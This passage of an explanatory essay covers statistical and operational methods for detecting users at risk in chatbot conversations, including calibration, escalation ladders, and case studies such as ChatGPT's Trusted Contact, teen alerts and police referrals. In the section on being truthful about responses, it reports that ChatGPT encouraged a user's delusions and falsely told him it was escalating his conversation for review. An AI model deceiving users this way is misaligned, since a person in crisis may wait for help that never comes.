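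The boundary is also higher than it needs to be. With the invented rates, a boundary of 100 gives false alarms for only about 0.47% of safe users. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) attributes such gaps between the actual rate and the limit to overshoot, which has the same effect in Wald's test. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to find a lower boundary that keeps the false alarm rate within the limit. In this example, a boundary of 62.5 gives a rate of about 0.84% and lets the system raise an alarm after two signals with an ordinary message between them. A developer who sets a maximum number of messages may be able to lower the boundary further, but the guarantee may fail if monitoring continues past that maximum.

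### When messages repeat each other

An e-process requires the developer to know how safe users write, including how often they repeat themselves. If a system applies the full ratio of 10 again when a user repeats a signal, it counts the same evidence twice.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* found strong clustering in chatbot replies. Across 6,237 replies from 705 conversations, a reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as average to contain a given risk factor, such as claiming to have emotions, if the previous reply contained it. Different risk factors appeared in the same reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as they would have by chance. The conversations came from a study of delusions, and users' messages may cluster more or less strongly than the replies.

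Suppose safe users' signals clustered about as strongly as the top of the first range. After one signal, the chance of another would rise from 4% to about 30%. The second bet would then multiply the total by an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.625, or about 3.4, even though the user is safe. With a boundary of 100, 1.2% of safe users would set off an alarm within two messages, which already exceeds the 1% limit.

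Calculating each ratio in light of the earlier messages fixes this. Suppose that after one signal, users in danger send another 60% of the time and safe users do so 30% of the time. The second signal then has a ratio of 60% divided by 30%, or 2, and an ordinary message after a signal has a ratio of 40% divided by 70%, or 0.57. The average ratio for safe users is again 1. The same correction applies when two classifiers flag one message. A classifier for hopelessness adds little evidence if it usually flags messages that a classifier for poor sleep has already flagged.

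Developers would have to estimate these ratios from data. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, to stop attempts that are going to fail. For each step, it trains a small classifier on all the scores so far, so the classifier can learn how much evidence a repeated bad score adds. It then removes the base rate from the classifier's output, which leaves a likelihood ratio.

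An estimated ratio may not be a fair bet, though, so a boundary of 1/α no longer guarantees a false alarm rate of at most α. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore also offer a version of their method that sets the boundary from labeled examples.

### Choosing the threshold from labeled conversations

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, doesn't need likelihood ratios at all. The developer collects n conversations that reviewers have confirmed as harmless, runs the detector on each, and records the highest score it reaches. The threshold is the lowest one for which

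n / (n + 1) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here R is the share of the n conversations that the threshold would wrongly flag, and α is the permitted false alarm rate. The second term counts the next conversation as if it were wrongly flagged.

With 999 harmless conversations and a limit of 1%, the threshold can flag at most nine of them, so it is set just above the tenth-highest score. A new harmless conversation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. It sets off an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which happens 1% of the time.

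This also accounts for repeated looks, since each conversation counts once, by its highest score, whether it has five messages or 500. Repetition within a conversation doesn't matter either, because the calibration conversations contain the same kind of repetition.

The argument assumes that the 999 calibration conversations and the new one are exchangeable, which means that their joint probability is the same in any order. Messages within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable. A developer would break the assumption by calibrating on paid actors and then monitoring real users, or by taking 50 conversations from one talkative user.

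The quantity the developer limits must also move in only one direction as the threshold rises. False alarms qualify, because raising the threshold can only reduce them. Misses qualify too, and a developer can limit them by running the same procedure on conversations with danger and choosing the highest threshold that satisfies the formula. A combined count of false alarms and misses doesn't qualify, because raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail almost completely when the quantity can move in both directions.

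Even when the assumptions hold, the 1% false alarm rate is an average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this average is taken over the choice of calibration data as well as the new case. A developer calibrates only once, and with 999 conversations the true false alarm rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. For the developer to be 95% sure that the true rate is under 1%, the method in *E-valuator* would let the threshold flag four of the 999 instead of nine. The method would need at least 299 harmless conversations to set any threshold at all.

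### One threshold compared with a running score

A single calibrated threshold uses only the latest score, while an e-process uses the whole history, so one might expect the threshold to do worse. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared the two at detecting unsafe or incorrect chatbot output in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, giving both the same scores and calibration data.

Neither the e-process nor the simple thresholds were better overall. The e-process with a calibrated boundary caught the most on conversations in which testers tried to get harmful replies, while the simple thresholds did so on a set of single exchanges that the monitors read word by word. The thresholds raised alarms earlier in all the tests, and for wrong solutions to math problems they raised them about halfway through on average. The e-process with the uncalibrated boundary of 1/α exceeded its permitted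 false alarm rate for one of the two models solving the problems, at limits of 5% and 10%.

The advantage in speed may be smaller than it looks. Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the cases each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches some difficult cases late will look slower. A single threshold can also take earlier evidence into account, because the classifiers that produced the scores had processed everything up to that point. A threshold on a classifier that processes one message at a time would miss a slow build-up of weak signs.

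The quality of the classifier mattered more than the choice between methods. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful conversations when they used a classifier trained for the task, but none caught more than 80% with Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. In another test, Schirmer and colleagues replaced a specialized checker of math solutions with the solving model's own word-by-word probabilities. At a false alarm limit of around 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%.

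Calibration can't add information that the scores lack. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) quantifies a similar limit for language models that may decline to answer. On one set of factual questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time. To guarantee an error rate of 10%, any valid method would have to withhold at least 78% of the answers.

### A guarantee against late detection

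For a user in danger, the more important guarantee is that the system will act in time. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, provide one for a different problem, in which a user tries over several messages to get prohibited content from a chatbot. Reviewers or language models mark the last turn at which ending the conversation would still have been acceptable. The developer then calibrates on harmful conversations only, and counts a late stop as a failure. The theorem says that for a new harmful conversation,

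probability of stopping no later than the last acceptable turn ≥ γ

where the developer chooses γ. It requires the harmful conversations to be exchangeable, and the developer must not have used them to design the score.

The theorem doesn't cover harmless conversations, so a system that refused to talk to anyone would satisfy it. A system's usefulness therefore depends on its false refusal rate, the share of harmless conversations that it ends. The table shows the best versions of Conf-Guard at two settings. Zhang and colleagues chose the second setting so that Conf-Guard's false refusal rate would match or fall just below that of GPT-4.1 acting as the detector.

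| Harmful conversations | Missed at 5% false refusals | Missed at the second setting | False refusals at the second setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a language model (four datasets) | 3.4–12.5% | 7.7–34.1% | 0% |
| Written by people, ordinary chatbot | 19.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Written by people, chatbot told to comply | 47.2% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The results are much worse for messages that people wrote, which are the kind a real system would receive. In the last row, the setting with 5% false refusals guaranteed stopping only 44.5% of harmful conversations in time. The guarantee held, but few developers would accept one that low. The zeros in the first row are also weaker evidence than they look, because each dataset had only 208 harmless test conversations. A system that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless conversations could still make no errors in a sample that small.

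A developer could apply the same theorem to danger by replacing the last acceptable turn with the last turn at which an intervention would have come in time. Reviewers would find it harder to agree on that turn. Three annotators of Conf-Guard's data were unanimous on about 90% of turns, whereas the psychologists in the Sword Health study often disagreed about where risk began. The theorem guarantees agreement with the labels, so if reviewers mark danger too late, the system will also detect it too late.

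### Who bears the errors

An overall false alarm rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for nine tenths of users and 5.5% for the rest. The guarantee would still hold, even though the second group's rate would be eleven times the first's.

Differences in how people write could easily produce such a gap. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* reports that a language-model judge flagged 26.7% of replies from Replika, a companion chatbot, for claiming to have a body. Of the flagged replies, 77.1% described actions between asterisks, as people do in role-play, compared with 25.1% of the others. The researchers couldn't tell whether the judge had found real claims or misread fiction. A danger detector might react the same way to users who write fiction or role-play.

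The limit also applies to each conversation, not to each person. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a user who starts 300 harmless conversations in a year has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a gentle question. If it alerts a friend, the developer should calibrate on each user's whole year instead of single conversations.

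A developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, but each group needs its own labeled conversations. For a 1% limit on false alarms, the formula requires at least 99 harmless conversations, which are easy to collect for most languages. For a 1% limit on misses, it requires at least 99 conversations that involve danger. At a base rate of one in 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 99,000 randomly chosen conversations for each group to find that many. The system can detect which language a user writes in, but it would have to guess their age or ethnicity, and guessing is intrusive.

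A threshold set with only the minimum number of dangerous conversations is unstable. With 99 of them and a 1% limit on missed cases, the threshold has to catch every one, so it depends entirely on the least alarming conversation. One very reserved user, or one mistaken label, could push the threshold so low that it flags a large share of harmless conversations.

Reviewers need to label some randomly chosen low-scoring conversations as well as the ones the classifier flags, and give each low-scoring one more weight to make up for the low sampling rate. Labeling only flagged conversations would save work, but the calibration data would then exclude the users the classifier missed, and the measured miss rate would be too low.

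### When users or models change

A threshold's error rate may change over time after calibration. Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to the replies they get and companies update the models. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* also warns against assuming that calibration carries over to real traffic.

Zhang and colleagues tested such a change by calibrating Conf-Guard on ten kinds of attempt and testing it on three others. The guarantee still held in most but not all cases. The change was fairly mild, since the same language models wrote both sets of conversations. A new chatbot model that encourages users to talk more about their feelings could change the scores of both harmless and dangerous conversations.

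Xie recommends monitoring error rates after launch, including the rates for particular groups. If they shift, the developer should suspend the guarantee until it has recalibrated. This is practical for false alarms, because reviewers can check a sample of alarms every week. A rise in misses is much harder to notice. If a detector's miss rate doubled from 10% to 20%, reviewers would need roughly 200 cases of danger from before the change and another 200 from after it to have a good chance of seeing the difference, and they would have to find those cases without using the detector.

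### Asking a language model for the probability

A developer could also skip the classifier and ask a language model for the probability that the user is in danger. There appears to be no published test of whether these probabilities match how often users are in danger, or whether they differ by language or dialect. The closest evidence is about harmful content.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave six general-purpose models about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, and asked each model whether to flag each text and how confident it was. All six were overconfident. The average gap between their accuracy and the probabilities they assigned to their answers ranged from 13 to 37 percentage points. Their confidence ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 were closer to their accuracy, but still too high. These were small open models, several generations behind the leading chatbots.

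Two of the models made opposite errors that the averages did not show. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts. Its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful texts but off by 73 points on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B rarely flagged harmless texts but missed 54% of the harmful ones, although it was the best calibrated of the five models Hu ranked.

A model can therefore be well calibrated and still be a poor detector. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model whose stated confidence always equals its overall accuracy. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a chatbot that put every user's probability of danger at 0.1% would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would never detect anyone.

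Hu corrected much of the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every answer by one number. This reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. If the number is 3, for example, a stated 99% becomes 82%. Temperature scaling doesn't change how the texts rank, so it makes no difference to a developer who takes the threshold from labeled conversations, but a developer who compares the stated probability with an action threshold needs it.

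That developer also has to adjust for the base rate. Half of Hu's texts were harmful. If one in 1,000 were harmful instead, a correct 90% probability that a text is harmful would fall to 0.9%.

Newer models may be better calibrated, at least on some tasks. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well language models convey the likelihood of an event in words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for calibration, while most of the others did badly. But when models had to convey how uncertain an estimate was, none scored above 0.40.

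Even a model with accurate probabilities may not act on them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers, which should have made models decline to answer more often. The models' confidence stayed as informative as before, but they still answered when they should have declined. This is another reason to separate estimating the probability from choosing what to do.

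Testing for differences between dialects would be fairly simple. Clinicians who speak a dialect could rewrite a set of conversations in it without changing what the user reveals, and the developer could compare the detector's scores for the two versions. Hu found that two of the models flagged a harmless self-description, which is one reason to include such remarks in the test. Matching scores wouldn't prove that the detector works equally well for speakers of both dialects, because they may also describe distress differently. To find that out, the developer would need real conversations from each group.

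## Choosing among responses, from a question to a call for help

If a chatbot has only one way to intervene, no single threshold will suit everyone. A system that can only call emergency services should wait until danger is more likely than not, and by then it will have done nothing for most of the people in danger. An escalation ladder avoids this problem by using an ordered set of interventions, each more intrusive than the last and each with its own threshold.

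### What a ladder gains over a single alarm

The table applies the earlier illustrative thresholds to users who have sent five messages, with the same invented signal rates and a base rate of one in 1,000. Users also get any milder interventions that their probability justifies.

| Signals in five messages | Probability of danger | Most intrusive step justified | Share of users in danger | Share of other users |
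| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 0.15% or less | none | 33.7% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 2.4% | offer a crisis line | 34.6% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 28% | alert the chosen contact | 23.0% | 0.06% |
| 4 or 5 | 86% or more | call emergency services | 8.7% | 0.001% |

In a million conversations, a system that could only call emergency services would reach 87 of the 1,000 users in danger. With its threshold lowered to 2%, it would reach 663, but it would also send police or an ambulance to about 14,700 people who were safe. The ladder offers both groups a crisis line and calls emergency services for only about 100 people, 87 of whom are in danger.

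Mild interventions can also come early because they are easy to undo. A safe user can ignore a crisis line number they don't need and carry on with the recipe. Nobody can take back a police visit or an alert to a relative, so it makes more sense to wait for another message or have someone check before taking those steps.

The check is usually a human reviewer, who works like one more test. Suppose that 1,000 flagged conversations each have a 10% probability of danger, and that reviewers confirm 80 of the 100 real cases and wrongly confirm 45 of the other 900. Then 64% of the alerts sent are right, compared with 10% without review. But the reviewers miss 20 people in danger and delay help for the other 80. Review is also less useful if the reviewer sees only the text that misled the classifier, since a convincing short story about a shooting may fool both.

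### Early warning scores in hospitals

Hospitals use scores tied to graded responses to catch patients who are getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians published the current version of Britain's National Early Warning Score, NEWS2, in 2017. Nurses record a patient's breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. Each measurement gets 0 to 3 points depending on how abnormal it is, and a patient on extra oxygen gets 2 more.

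| Score | Minimum frequency of checks | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | every 12 hours | routine care |
| 1–4 in total | every 4–6 hours | a nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 on any one measurement | every hour | urgent review by the ward's medical team |
| 5–6 in total | every hour | urgent assessment by a clinician trained in acute illness |
| 7 or more in total | continuous | emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills |

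A higher score changes both how closely the nurses watch the patient and who comes to help. A chatbot company could do something similar by having a slower, more accurate model read the rest of a conversation after the first worrying sign.

NEWS2 also has a separate rule for one very abnormal measurement, because several normal ones could otherwise hide it in the total. A chatbot needs the same exception. If someone plainly states that they intend to end their life tonight, the chatbot should respond even if none of their earlier messages were worrying.

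These scores predict well which patients will deteriorate, but it is less clear that acting on them saves lives. In a trial that Ken Hillman and colleagues published in 2005, 12 of 23 Australian hospitals introduced emergency teams that staff could call when a patient met set criteria. Those hospitals made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others, but the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was about the same in both groups. Staff often didn't call the team even when a patient met the criteria.

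Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported better results in 2020 from 19 hospitals in California. A computer model scored the patients, and remote nurses reviewed its alerts before contacting the hospital's rapid response team. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the risk of death within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower than among similar patients in hospitals that had not yet started using the system. The hospitals were not assigned at random, so other changes may explain part of the difference. Even so, early warning still helped when nurses checked the alerts first.

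Too many alarms make staff slower to respond, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Barbara Drew and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from monitors on 77 intensive care beds. They checked about 12,700 alarms that had signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false. At a children's hospital, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues found that nurses responded more slowly the more needless alarms they had heard in the previous two hours.

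Chatbot users may likewise learn to ignore a crisis line that appears after every sad remark. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* predicts that a California law will have this effect, because companies that fear lawsuits will show the 988 crisis line number at any hint of distress or end the conversation. A single needless offer does little harm by itself. But if it teaches the user to ignore a later offer that might have helped, its harm includes some of that lost benefit, and the threshold for making it should be higher.

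### The Columbia scale

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale is a series of increasingly serious questions. Its short version, which people without clinical training can use, starts with whether someone has wished to be dead and whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves. Anyone who has had thoughts of killing themselves is then asked whether they have considered how they might do it, whether they have any intention of acting, and whether they have worked out a plan. Everyone gets the final question, about past suicidal behavior.

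A common scheme treats a wish to be dead, or suicidal thoughts without a method, as low risk. It treats thoughts about a method as moderate risk, and intention, a plan or suicidal behavior in the past three months as high risk. Each hospital or school decides what to do at each level, which might be a referral for low risk and constant supervision for high risk.

The scale sets the level from the person's own answers, which avoids much of the guesswork involved when a chatbot waits for signs to appear. It also shows which questions would be most informative. For example, learning that someone with suicidal thoughts intends to act on them changes the response more than another remark about poor sleep would.

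All Points North's *Zero of 29 AI Chatbots Provided Adequate Suicide-Crisis Responses* summarizes a 2025 study that tested chatbots with messages built on this scale, in which the risk the user expressed rose step by step. None of the 29 chatbots responded adequately, and only a little over half were "marginally sufficient". Many of those chatbots are now several generations old.

The lowest step may be the hardest for language models to recognize. Hanson reports in *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that models respond fairly well to explicit suicidal intent but inconsistently to passive thoughts of death. In one test, a model treated a remark about wondering about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. A gentle follow-up question would have been appropriate whether the remark was philosophical or a sign of suicidal thoughts.

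People who have suicidal thoughts may deny them, so a low result on this scale, like a low risk score, is no reason to withhold help.

### The duty to protect

Therapists face a legal version of this decision when a patient may harm someone else. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, said he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. His clinicians decided he needed to be confined and told the campus police. The police released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. He killed her about two months after he disclosed his plan.

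Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists have a duty to protect a reasonably identifiable person when they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. California therapists can now meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 US states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it, and four that have neither rule.

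The test covers how serious the danger is and whether someone could identify the victim, which largely determines whether a warning can help. It doesn't require the violence to be imminent. If it did, a therapist might have kept quiet about Poddar, who waited two months to act.

The case also shows how much a warning's effect depends on who receives it. The clinicians told the police, but Tarasoff still died, partly because nobody told her. In the threshold formula, the benefit of a referral is lower when the recipient may not prevent the harm, however accurate the prediction is.

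### What ChatGPT does when a user may be suicidal

Most prominent AI companies now use several interventions. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, sorts them into six types, from crisis line referrals to therapeutic techniques such as grounding, which directs a person's attention to their surroundings.

ChatGPT shows local crisis lines, refuses to give instructions for self-harm, and encourages users to contact professionals, people they trust or, in the most serious cases, emergency services. Since May 2026 adults can also opt in to an alert to a friend or relative, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes step by step:

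1. The user names one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring later detects signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
3. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation.
4. If the reviewers agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app. It gives the general reason and encourages them to check in, but it includes nothing from the chat.

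OpenAI aims to complete the review within an hour. That could be far too long for someone about to act, but the crisis line appears in the chat without waiting for a reviewer.

This alert is easier to justify than most because the user has chosen who will hear about a crisis. That makes a false alarm less of a betrayal, so the formula allows a lower threshold. The notice before the review also lets the user reach out first, although it may lead some users to write less openly.

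The feature's main weakness is that it does nothing for people who never set it up. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that setup may be a challenge for someone in crisis. Users would be more likely to enroll if OpenAI offered the feature when they open an account, since most of them are well then.

A chatbot should also be truthful about which responses it can carry out. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analyzed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had encouraged in grand delusions for nearly a month. When Brooks wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. A user in crisis who believed such a claim might wait for help that nobody was sending.

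### Alerts that did not reach parents

Since September 2025, OpenAI has offered alerts to parents who link their account to their teenager's. If OpenAI's systems and human reviewers detect possible acute distress, the parent gets a notice without a transcript. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and added notices about eating disorders.

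Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* tested whether these alerts arrive. The nonprofit, which rates media and technology for families, created more than a dozen new accounts, all linked to a parent's. Testers played four invented teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but none produced an alert.

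The testers did receive four alerts during weeks of broader testing on two other accounts. They used the first account before the August launch, and child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of its 990 prompts warranted crisis resources. That account's two alerts came three hours and three days after the first such disclosure. On the later account, 251 of 450 prompts warranted crisis resources, and both alerts came within an hour of the testing on those topics.

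Common Sense Media concludes that the alerts seem to depend on accumulated history instead of the severity of what a teenager writes. That would be a serious design fault, because a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework might disclose a crisis for the first time without setting off an alert. NEWS2 would have the same fault without its rule for a single very abnormal measurement.

The tests don't establish that history is the cause, though. The accounts that produced alerts were paid, while the new ones were free. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and some of the new accounts had been linked for less time. That delay can't explain why accounts linked for longer produced no alerts. The classifier may also have flagged some of the conversations, and reviewers may have dismissed them or never reached them. An outside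 tester can't tell these failures apart, but OpenAI could check its own records.

A fault in one of the milder responses affects more people than a fault in one of the stronger ones. A crisis referral is one of the milder responses and needs no linked account or reviewer, but after the August launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the referrals that the psychiatrists considered warranted. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that the teen version does not behave very differently from the previous one, and that parents would have no way of knowing this.

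Faster alerts are possible, but they aren't always safer. In Common Sense Media's tests of mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. But one of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting him could have put her in more danger. Adults choose their own trusted contact, whereas a teenager's alert goes to whichever parent linked the account. A better system would let teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, and would have reviewers look for signs of abuse before notifying anyone.

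### Ending a chat, closing an account and calling the police

OpenAI has a different set of escalating responses for users who may harm others. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence, and the company is also working on alerts for pauses.

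In April 2026, OpenAI described how it handles more serious cases. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff assess the flagged messages along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate the case or ban the user, who can then appeal. Signs of serious real-world harm lead to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

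Ending a chat and closing an account are more intrusive than offering a crisis line, but they don't necessarily protect anyone better. They stop ChatGPT from helping with an attack, which matters if its help would make a difference, but not a person who already has a weapon and a plan. They also cut the company off from further evidence. A developer who ranks interventions only by how intrusive they are could mistake a ban for strong protection.

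OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly one for every five million of its more than one billion weekly users. The company did not report figures for earlier quarters, the countries involved, or how many referrals led to arrests (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, so OpenAI now appears to start these exchanges far more often than governments do.

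OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The information went from OpenAI to the FBI and then to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation.

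Neither the arrest nor the release shows whether he would have hurt anyone. The referral may have saved a child's life if the plan was real, but if it was a fantasy, a man lost nearly two months of freedom and contact with his son. The lawyer's objection is reasonable either way, because a reviewer would need ChatGPT's replies to tell a plan from a story that he and ChatGPT were writing together. We can't learn how often referrals are right from a count of them, but we could from the Community Safety Report that OpenAI has promised for early 2027, if it includes outcomes.

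### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations. Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026). Company leaders applied a higher threshold and decided against it. OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone.

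On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother in the town of Tumbler Ridge, then attacked a nearby secondary school. She killed eight people in all before killing herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's artificial intelligence minister that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June. She added that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, so that it could refer an account even if the user had not mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack. She said it would now refer the account reviewed in June. The company also promised to give the Canadian police a direct contact and to regularly review the thresholds its automated systems use.

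In this case, the detector and the step that sent the conversations to human reviewers both worked. The failure was in the decision about what to do next. Better classifiers would not have changed that decision, though they might have found the second account.

It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable at the time, because OpenAI has not published how many other accounts had similar conversations that were not followed by violence. Most people would have wanted the police to hear about all of them if there were ten, but referring 50,000 would have made the dangerous one hard to pick out. The loosened criteria suggest that OpenAI now believes it can refer such cases without making an unmanageable number of reports.

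The police also had information that OpenAI lacked. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* reports that they had repeatedly gone to Van Rootselaar's address because of her mental health. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such conversations are 100 times as common among people who go on to attack someone as among everyone else. If an unknown user starts with a one in a million chance of attacking someone, the conversations raise it to about one in 10,000. They raise it to about 9% for someone whom the police already put at one in 1,000. OpenAI might reasonably have seen too little evidence to act while it and the police together had enough.

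An earlier case had the opposite problem, because the danger was imminent by any definition but nobody had seen the evidence. In January 2025 a soldier set off an explosion in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, five days after asking ChatGPT for help with his preparations. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that an OpenAI investigator found the conversations only after the police had identified him. OpenAI later built an internal alert channel for worrying activity, and in June that monitoring flagged Van Rootselaar.

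### Other companies and the laws

Anthropic's published measures concentrate on the milder steps. In December 2025 it described a classifier that scans conversations on Claude for signs of suicide risk and shows a banner with crisis lines and other human support. Anthropic has also let some Claude models end abusive conversations since August 2025, but it instructs them not to do so when the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. OpenAI, by contrast, plans to end chats fixated on violence. Staying in the conversation gives the chatbot a chance to calm the user down and learn more, but ending it prevents the chatbot from giving further help with an attack.

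In tests of ten chatbots by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses and often suggested crisis lines when it refused to help, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. Eight of the ten chatbots helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses. Getting those eight to refuse would be more urgent than giving them a new way to alert the police.

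In November 2025, Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, barred people under 18 from open-ended chat. This ban doesn't require estimating the danger to each user, but it also shuts out teenagers who were never at risk. The company's reports to parents list how long a teenager spent chatting and with which characters, but not what the teenager wrote, so they would not reveal a crisis.

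Lior describes a lawsuit alleging that Google's systems flagged Jonathan Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but that Google never restricted the account. Gavalas died by suicide, and his father blames the Gemini chatbot. A court has yet to test these claims, and many of the flagged messages could have been harmless. But if the complaint is accurate, Google had a detector without graduated responses tied to it, and repeated flags did not change how it handled the account.

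Some US states now require at least the first step. California's law on companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs, requires operators to give a crisis service referral to users who express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm. Hanson counts nearly a dozen states with similar laws, none of which specifies when a chatbot must end a conversation.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analyzes a bill that would require a fuller series of escalating responses when a user's statement reasonably indicates a desire to harm themselves or others. After the first such statement, the chatbot would have to show a warning and the 988 crisis line. After another within 72 hours, it would have to stop responding until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation and decided what to do.

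The rule is easy to understand, and moderators would have to record their reasons. But it counts statements without considering how serious they are. Two vague remarks 71 hours apart would stop the chat, while an explicit plan would bring up only a warning if it was the user's first such statement. Many people live with suicidal thoughts for years, and they could lose access repeatedly. The committee's summary also mentions no deadline for the moderator, so someone could lose the chatbot late at night and wait until morning for a person to respond. The bill would be safer if it required an immediate response to explicit plans and set a time limit for the review.

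### More flags than reviewers can read

A ladder with human checks works only if there are enough people to do the checks. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a billion weekly users would include roughly 1.5 million such people. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, OpenAI would need about 6,250 full-time reviewers. If it sent reviewers only the most worrying 1%, it would need about 63, but the classifier would handle the other 99% of cases without human review.

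Waiting times also rise sharply when a team is nearly at capacity. If a team can review 100 conversations an hour and 90 are flagged, the average wait in a standard queueing model is only a few minutes. If a lower threshold brings in 10% more flags, the average wait rises to about an hour, which is OpenAI's whole target time for Trusted Contact. If 101 arrive every hour, the queue keeps growing.

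A developer choosing the threshold for human review needs to consider reviewers' workload as well as harms and benefits, because each extra flag delays all the others, including the urgent ones, unless reviewers take the most urgent first. Sorting by urgency helps a great deal, but it can leave slowly building cases at the back of the queue indefinitely. The developer could prevent this by setting a maximum wait for every flag and hiring enough reviewers to meet it.

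Clinicians and crisis counselors could also take over some of the work. A contributor to Psychiatric Times (2025) wants chatbot companies to help fund crisis services such as 988 so that they can take direct handoffs. Handoffs would be a useful step between showing a phone number and alerting someone else, since many users never call the number.

### Earlier referral or fewer wrongful visits

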